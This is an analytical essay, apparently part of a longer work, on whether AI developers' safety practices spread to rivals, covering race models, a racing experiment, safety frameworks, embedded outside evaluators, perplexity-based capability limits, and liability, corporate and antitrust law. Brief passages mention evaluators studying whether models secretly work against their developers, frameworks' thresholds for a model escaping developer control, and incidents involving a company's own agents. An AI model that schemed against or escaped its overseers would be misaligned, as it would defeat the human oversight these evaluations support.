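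Suppose the tests are perfect, so a firm learns nothing from an early release that it couldn't learn privately. Immediate release brings an expected loss of 10 in the first period. A head start is worth 30, but only if both technologies prove safe, because a firm whose rival's product is unsafe has no competitor to get ahead of. Each technology has an even chance of being safe. If the two are unrelated, there is a 25% chance that both are safe, so the head start is worth 7.5 on average and the firm waits. If both rely on the same methods, they are either both safe or both unsafe, so the head start is worth 15 on average and the firm releases early. For this reason, Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

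When private tests are poor, similarity can have the opposite effect. A rival's release then shows a firm whether its own product is safe, so each would like the other to go first. As a result, fewer firms may release early than would maximize their joint profits. A firm that holds back while its rival goes ahead loses market share, but it can learn from the rival's accidents.

Some races to release early are assurance games, in which each firm would wait if it trusted the other to wait. Choi and colleagues attribute these races to fear of missing out. A credible promise to wait might prevent such a race.

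All of this assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That is reasonable for a faulty self-driving system, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download or for an accident that nobody can undo. In those cases, by the time a firm learns from a rival's mistake, it may be too late for everyone.

### An experiment with a two-player race

The models assume that firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if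 both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

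These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe against a cautious rival. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

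The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions. It did not support either of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The other findings are more tentative because they come from analyses that the researchers decided on afterwards.

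The clearest finding is that people responded to their opponents. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the analysis that best supports it, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). In a simpler version of the analysis, the effect was in the opposite direction.

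Even the response to opponents is uncertain. Two careless players will often make unsafe choices one after another, whether or not either is reacting to the other. In a regression that allowed some pairs to be more careless than others, the estimated response was less than half as large as in the comparable analysis and no longer quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). A firm therefore can't infer from this experiment that its own restraint would make a competitor more careful. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when an accident would harm outsiders.

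## Whether rivals copy a stricter standard

The displacement estimates assumed that rivals keep their current standards whatever the stricter firm does. If they copy the stricter standard instead, a net loss to society can become a net gain. In one of those cases, rivals twice as dangerous as the adopter took 60% of its sales, and expected harm rose by 6 million a year. With the measure's cost of 8 million, a year of adopting it alone left society 14 million worse off. But if all three firms met the standard, expected harm would fall from 100 million a year to 15 million, a gain of 61 million after paying for the measure at every plant. A firm could therefore justify trying the measure for a year, and dropping it if nobody followed, if it saw more than a 23% chance that both rivals would then comply for even one year. If they would comply for ten years, a chance of a little over 2% would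 be enough.

Anthropic's strategy depends on rivals copying stricter standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the strategy a race to the top. He uses the phrase to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### How a practice spreads

Customers can make rivals copy a safety practice if they can tell which product is safer and are willing to pay for it. This is less likely when the danger is to people other than the customers.

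Amodei emphasizes recruiting as the main way a firm can influence its rivals' standards. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This can work only where skilled people are scarce and have several offers, and where the rival believes the reason they give. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he doesn't count the cases or name the practices.

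An insurer can charge careful firms less, but it needs enough past accidents to know which precautions reduce claims, so it can do this for workplace accidents but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. Courts can also put pressure on rivals, because an injured person can point to the stricter firm as proof that a precaution was practical, though this requires an injury and someone to sue. Regulators can require all firms to adopt one firm's practice if they can describe it precisely and inspect for it.

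A firm that adopts a standard also shows its rivals how much the standard costs, which could persuade them to copy it if they had overestimated the cost. In the three-firm example, though, every firm already knows that the measure costs 8 million and would still lose money by copying it. Customers, recruits, insurers and courts would together have to make adoption worth at least another 8 million a year to each rival.

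### Hospitals, cars and chemical plants

In 1985 nine Harvard teaching hospitals, which shared a malpractice insurer, agreed on minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. Eichhorn and colleagues published the standards in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in August 1986, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards that October.

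Eichhorn (1989), in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury Through Safety Monitoring*, counted ten serious accidents among about 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about 69%, but with only eleven accidents in total, there was about a one in five chance that at most one would fall in the later period even if the standards had made no difference. Nationally, Cheney and colleagues (2006), in *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage*, found that the share of malpractice claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell between 1975 and 2000. The fall seemed unrelated to the spread of two newer monitors, which measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath, so anaesthesia was evidently becoming safer for other reasons as well.

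The standards spread, but it is less clear how many lives they saved. They had unusual advantages. The monitoring was cheap, hospitals and their insurers paid for many of the accidents, and a hospital that watched its patients more closely didn't lose them to a competitor. A professional society could also write one standard for everyone.

Volvo sold its first car with a three-point seat belt in August 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent for free. It gave up a possible advantage but removed one reason for rivals not to copy the belt. In 1967 Nils Bohlin, who designed the belt, reported on a study of 28,000 accidents involving Volvos. He found that no belted occupant had died at less than about 60 miles an hour, while unbelted occupants had died at speeds as low as 12. By then American regulators had ordered carmakers to fit lap and shoulder belts to the outer front seats of new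 cars from January 1968. Even so, only about one American driver in seven wore a belt in 1984, and use rose substantially only after states began to require it.

A firm that adopts a stricter standard alone can discourage its rivals from following if the attempt looks like a failure. Ford's experience is the usual evidence that safety doesn't sell. For its 1956 models it advertised a safety package with a deep-dish steering wheel and stronger door latches, and offered lap belts and a padded dashboard as extras. New Chevrolet registrations exceeded Ford's by about 190,000 that year, up from about 67,000 in 1955, and Ford soon dropped the campaign. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader blamed pressure from General Motors for Ford's retreat. The whole market had shrunk after a record year, and Ford's output fell by about 3% in the 1956 model year, while Chevrolet's fell by about 8%. Buyers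 also had other reasons to prefer one make to the other. The figures don't show that safety reduced Ford's sales, but for years people in the industry believed that it had.

Nearly every large chemical firm adopted the same safety programme, but it didn't produce the hoped-for results. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members at about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong. Members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they did so more slowly. The association didn't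 require outside audits in those years, so a careless firm could benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its standards.

Later research suggests that the programme did affect some risks. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants. In a separate paper, the same two economists found that membership made accidents much less likely. If both estimates are right, a possible explanation is that firms have more reason to prevent explosions, which can destroy their own plants, than emissions, which mostly harm the neighbours.

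### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework by a frontier developer, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI released a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks or drafts in February 2025.

The order fits a race to the top, but other causes also contributed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and was then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and was recommending it to developers generally. Governments were also pressing for published policies. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next international AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That deadline explains the cluster of documents in February much better than a delayed reaction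 to Anthropic does. Anthropic's example may still have helped indirectly, by giving governments something concrete to ask for. California now requires such a framework from the largest developers.

Most of the frameworks cover similar dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but their commitments vary much more. In its first version, Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Google, in its first version, described its measures largely as recommendations and plans. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but set no threshold for a model escaping its developer's control. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

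Rivals copied the type of document Anthropic published more closely than the promise to pause that made Anthropic's version demanding. Anthropic itself gave up that promise in February 2026. Counting published frameworks would reveal neither fact, just as counting the members of Responsible Care reveals little about pollution.

### Access for outside evaluators

Anthropic's offer of 12 September 2026 is a better test because it was specific and rivals answered it the same day. Amodei committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" so that they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks.

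Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 in the morning and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor SpaceXAI, endorsed it an hour later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 in the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the essay's direction but said the details needed work. Altman also pledged that day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

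Anthropic began to deliver first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. Of the OpenAI pilots whose staffing and duration are both public, the largest is with Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The METR and Apollo teams are the same size but work on quite different terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

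| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months |
| Scope | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material needed to examine four agreed questions |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the employees in advance |
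| Publication | No prior approval, with redactions limited to a few categories | OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |

Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The other agreements are also narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

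Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Korbak may have a grievance, but the agreed terms support him, because access limited to approved colleagues and four topics is less than an employee ordinarily has.

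Anthropic doesn't give all its evaluators the access it gives METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only organisation in the highest of three access tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Mowshowitz, in a later commentary, thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has provided full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

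Altman's pledge is a very clear case of imitation, since he made it within hours and used Anthropic's own term. The access that followed had other causes too. OpenAI and its main competitors were already working with outside evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, months before Amodei's essay. All four later disclosed break-ins, which KTVU lists, and these gave each company its own reason to invite outsiders in.

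Politics was another common cause. Berkowitz notes that the September endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to force a pause. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent outside assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the company's agreements as support for that accord, and Mowshowitz observes that it doesn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. California also sued OpenAI that week over incidents including the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said only that the assessments supported its commitments, so ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes too far in saying that the company admits political pressure forced it to act. Still, the pressure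 was real, and the timing alone doesn't show how much access OpenAI would have given without it.

Anthropic's example probably changed the debate about OpenAI's access more than it changed the access itself. Journalists and former employees could hold OpenAI to the standard of "employee-like access" and compare its terms with those METR had at Anthropic. Without that standard or that comparison, four pilots with respected evaluators would have looked generous.

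### OpenAI and Google around Anthropic's delay

OpenAI proposed common limits on capability eight days before Anthropic announced, on 30 November, that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit not to cross these limits until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Altman backed the proposal.

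The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower values mean better predictions. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports OpenAI's published figures for its own models, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms for each token, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37% at 0.99 and about 50% at 0.69.

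Other developers can adopt such a limit only if the measure means the same thing at every company, which it currently doesn't. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, while another splits the word in two and gives each half 50%. Both assign the whole word the same probability, but the log-perplexity per token is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Measuring per character instead would remove this difference. The companies would also have to agree on a test text, since Pachocki concedes that each uses its own data.

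OpenAI published its figures without waiting for anyone else, although Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position. As of 23 November, Infobae had found no signed agreement and no public reply from another developer. A week later, Amodei called for a law "blocking the training or deployment of models" that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, the Associated Press reported. His proposal is close to what OpenAI wanted developers to agree on. But Amodei had been asking for common limits since September, so neither company clearly copied the other.

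A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published its next statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises a second principle, that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The statement largely develops Pachocki's proposal from the week before, although its timing suggests a reply to Anthropic. It also doesn't explain what would make its limits binding. UA.News notes that Amodei asks Congress for licensed auditors and an agency that could block dangerous models, while OpenAI explains neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

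Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have postponed a training run because Anthropic did. But only a few days have passed, and a developer might take months to change its training plans. OpenAI also slowed down before Anthropic did, which doesn't fit a race to the top led by Anthropic. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". Brockman has also said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. If either company followed the other, it was Anthropic. But both may have been reacting to the same growing danger, since OpenAI was responding to incidents involving its own agents and Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

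Google has publicly committed to less. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's first essay, and the company signed the White House Accord, but neither step requires it to delay a model or give outsiders employee-like access.

Companies that want to follow one another might still fail to, because, as OpenAI says of itself, they make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from being put "at a competitive disadvantage". If each company would be careful provided that the others were, they are in an assurance game, and independent evaluators at every developer could give them the confidence they lack. However, a company that preferred not to follow a stricter standard, whatever its rivals did, could make the same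 argument. It would reveal that preference if it refused to let evaluators report on it after its rivals had agreed to let evaluators report on them.

### Whether copying makes AI safe enough

Mowshowitz objects that the "top" to which Anthropic hopes to pull its rivals is itself "woefully inadequate". If he is right, every developer would fall short of what safety requires even if they all copied Anthropic perfectly. Suppose a standard cuts a 20% chance of catastrophe to 15%. A firm that persuaded all its rivals to adopt it would do a great deal of good, but the remaining risk would still be intolerable. Amodei would presumably reply that the standard can keep rising, as it did when he moved from safety frameworks to evaluators and limits on pace, but nothing in the process ensures that it rises as fast as the models improve.

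The least careful developer also has to copy the stricter standard. If customers and recruits persuade four companies out of five to adopt it, the fifth may still release a model that causes a disaster, and that company is likely to be the one that cares least about its reputation. Amodei wants legislation because voluntary measures, including setting an example, won't bind everyone.

Mowshowitz also doubts that what recruits say is reliable evidence. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, so rivals may get a false idea of what attracts talented people. He admits that this would usually do no harm where the practice is worthwhile. But it could also lead rivals to copy practices that look responsible but accomplish little.

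A more serious objection is that a careful company speeds up the race. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world, and its competitors respond by building better ones. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, though he thinks it can also do more to raise its rivals' standards. If rivals copying the stricter standard cuts the risk by a fifth and the faster race raises it by a quarter, the risk is unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic. Amodei believes the company's record supports its strategy, but checking that would require knowing how fast and how carefully OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

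Much therefore depends on how far ahead in capability a company must be before others copy its safety practices. Amodei says that a race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz replies that this weakens the case for racing to stay in front. The older cases tend to support Mowshowitz. Volvo was a small carmaker in 1959, yet its three-point seat belt is now in almost every car, while Ford was the second-largest manufacturer in the United States and its safety campaign ended within months. Rivals could fit Volvo's belt without paying for the patent, and the law eventually required them to fit it.

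## What the law requires and allows

A court can require a precaution that most of an industry hasn't taken. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A government station had broadcast a forecast of bad weather, but neither tug had a working radio. Only one coastal towing line regularly supplied its tugs with radios.

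In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled that following industry practice was no defence. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and that courts must decide in the end what care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that weighing the precaution against the loss was easy in this case, because a radio cost little compared with a lost cargo. American courts still treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. The main exception is medicine, where they usually judge doctors by the customs of the profession.

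### The Hand formula and the three firms

Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A barge carrying government flour had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Hand compared the burden of doing so (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). A firm is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which *B* < *PL*.

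If a precaution reduces the risk of an accident without removing it, *P* is the size of the reduction. The safety measure in the three-firm example cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points, and an accident costs outsiders 1,000 million, so *PL* is 15 million. The measure costs only 8 million, so a firm that leaves it out is negligent. If the firm also counts the 6 million in profit it would lose to its rivals, *B* rises to 14 million, which is still less than *PL*. A court would have good reason to ignore the lost profit, because the rivals would gain it.

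The formula doesn't include competitors' standards. They may help a court estimate what a precaution costs, but a firm can't escape liability to its neighbours by showing that its competitors expose theirs to the same danger.

Negligence law can give a firm a stronger incentive to adopt a safety measure than a rule that makes it pay for every accident. Under that stricter rule, as calculated earlier, a firm that is the only one to adopt the measure gains 1 million. Under negligence law, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, but a firm without the measure may have to pay for all its accidents, an expected 20 million a year. In that case, being the only firm to adopt the measure leaves it 6 million better off.

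This assumes that victims can prove the missing measure caused their loss. An American court normally asks whether the measure would more likely than not have prevented the accident. The full measure prevents three accidents in four, so victims can meet that test even if nobody knows how the accident began. The simpler version, which costs 2 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.5%, prevents only one in four. A firm that leaves it out is negligent by Hand's formula, because the measure costs less than the 5 million in expected losses it would prevent, but victims will often lose their case unless they can trace the accident to the missing precaution.

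Liability is also a weaker incentive for a firm that can't pay the damages, which lawyers call "judgment-proof". Suppose one of the three firms has assets worth 300 million. An accident can't cost it more than that, so its expected damages without the measure are only 6 million a year, and it is better off not adopting it. With these figures, the threat of a lawsuit makes adopting the measure alone worthwhile only for a firm with assets of more than 700 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this problem, along with competition and overconfidence, among the reasons why liability alone can produce too little care. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, which would then have its own reasons to inspect them. The law can also limit liability.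 Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps a nuclear operator's liability at the insurance available to the industry, although the harm from an accident could be greater.

### Liability and legal minimums for AI developers

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force", because a court deciding what is reasonable can look to documents such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. That is a strong way to put it, since a voluntary standard can serve as evidence in court only if someone sues, and the court may find the standard too strict or too lax.

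The ruling on the tugs is easier to apply to AI than the formula. A developer that leaves out a cheap and effective safeguard can't defend itself by showing that nobody else uses it. But a court needs some idea of *P* to apply the formula, and there may be no good estimate for the worst AI accidents.

Negligence law has other gaps. Courts often don't award compensation for purely financial losses, which may be all that a computer break-in causes. If a criminal misuses a model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues respond with a rule from nuclear law that keeps an operator with poor security liable for what intruders do. But a court or legislature would have to extend that rule to software.

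European law relies less on proof of carelessness. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, a producer is liable for injury, property damage and data loss caused by a defective product, even if it took care. A producer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, judged by the most advanced knowledge available. It therefore remains liable if the research existed, even if its whole industry was unaware of it. The EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

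Statutes set minimum standards that apply before anyone is hurt. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the results when they assess a new model for catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer chooses how strict its framework is, so a company that promises more than its rivals takes on a heavier legal duty.

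The EU's AI Act goes further. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't specify how small the remaining risk has to be.

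The United States has no comparable federal statute. The White House Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm also reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to them.

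Meeting a statutory minimum doesn't usually protect a firm from a negligence claim. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it fully complies with California's statute, but a court can still find that it should have done more.

### Spending shareholders' money on safety

American law gives managers wide discretion to exceed both legal requirements and their rivals' safety standards, even though this uses money that would otherwise go to shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue have to overcome that presumption, for instance by proving a conflict of interest or gross negligence.

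The rule protected one company that openly declined to do what all its competitors did. In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major league baseball team without floodlights. A shareholder, William Shlensky, sued, claiming that the team was losing money by playing only in daylight and that its president, Philip Wrigley, cared more about tradition and the neighbourhood around the ballpark than about profit. An Illinois court dismissed the case in 1968. The court thought a director might reasonably consider the effect on the neighbourhood, partly because a decline there could eventually hurt the team.

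Two other cases suggest where this discretion ends. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that he could expand production and sell cars for less, and he made clear that he thought the company had earned too much. The Michigan Supreme Court said that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford build his new factory, noting that judges aren't business experts.

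In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not pursue a policy that they admit isn't meant to increase its value for shareholders. The two men who controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, had adopted a plan to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from increasing its stake. They said they wanted to protect the site's culture of public service. The court cancelled the plan but didn't make craigslist charge for its advertisements.

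The directors of one of the three firms would have little to fear from either case. They could point to an expected 20 million a year in damages and say that the measure pays for itself. A board is at more legal risk if it announces that it is adopting a safeguard purely for the sake of strangers and that the company will never benefit. Few boards need to say that, since a major accident would also bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

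Directors can also be sued for doing too little about safety. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, shareholders sued the directors for having no system to keep the board informed about food safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, in an opinion by its chief justice, Leo Strine. In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* (2025), a lecture he gave after leaving the court, Strine wants the law to require directors to consider workers, customers and society, rather than leave this to their discretion. He expects that otherwise well-meaning executives will give in when shareholders demand that they keep up with less scrupulous competitors.

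Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty removes most of the risk in *eBay v. Newmark*, because the board can say openly that it is giving up profit to protect outsiders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company through which OpenAI runs its business.

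The public benefit corporation statute allows a board to protect outsiders' interests but does much less to require it. The statute doesn't say how much weight each interest should get, and courts will uphold any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A public benefit corporation that decided against the measure in the three-firm example would probably win if its shareholders sued.

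British directors must promote the company's success for its shareholders, while also considering the community and the environment. German boards run a company in the interest of the enterprise as a whole, which gives them more room than British directors to put other people ahead of shareholders.

These legal rules don't settle who ought to pay. The business judgment rule would protect a board that gave a modest sum to an opera house, but shareholders could still fairly ask why the directors were being generous with other people's money. Their complaint about the safety measure is weaker if the earlier argument is right that owners aren't entitled to what they save by endangering others. It is somewhat stronger when a safeguard goes beyond what the firm owes. Managers can then answer it by telling investors in advance, as Anthropic did when it warned that safety measures might slow it down.

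The answer also depends on what else the shareholders own. Those invested only in the adopting firm bear the whole loss of 14 million. A fund with equal stakes in all three firms recovers the 6 million that goes to the rivals, so its investors lose only 8 million. Investors who also live or own property near the plants may gain overall.

### Why a rise in the share price proves little

WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45 on 30 November 2026, the day the company announced the delay in training its next model. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped "on the news". One could conclude that investors reward caution, or at least that the delay cost shareholders nothing.

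But other things happened that day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investor website, mentions speculation about strong November revenue, reports of a coming announcement on encryption, and the share's entry into global MSCI indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever joins it, regardless of the company's plans. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated summary, lists the index purchases and a revenue estimate as good news for the share and the delay as bad news.

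The price was also unusually volatile. Anthropic had been listed only since 19 November, so there were six earlier trading days from which to judge a normal movement. The share had gained 24% between its low of $73.85 on 25 November and the close two days later, before the company announced any delay. The rise on 30 November added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, bringing it to nearly $1.42 trillion. A $10 billion loss to shareholders from the delay would have been less than 1% of the company's value, and nobody could have detected it within a $190 billion rise.

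Even a rise in the share price caused entirely by the announcement would be hard to interpret. Investors might have feared a longer delay, or expected a cautious company to get on better with regulators. The price also reflects what investors expect to earn and leaves out most of the gains and losses to outsiders.

### Acting alone and agreeing to act together

American antitrust law treats a firm that slows down on its own very differently from a group of firms that agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a violation requires at least two parties. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. These usually include agreements to fix prices or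 restrict output.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applies these rules to four ways of pausing AI development. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had set out the four in a proposal for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Form of pause | What triggers it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer's own decision, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
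| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor, which can stop all of them | Considerable, though easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None for complying |

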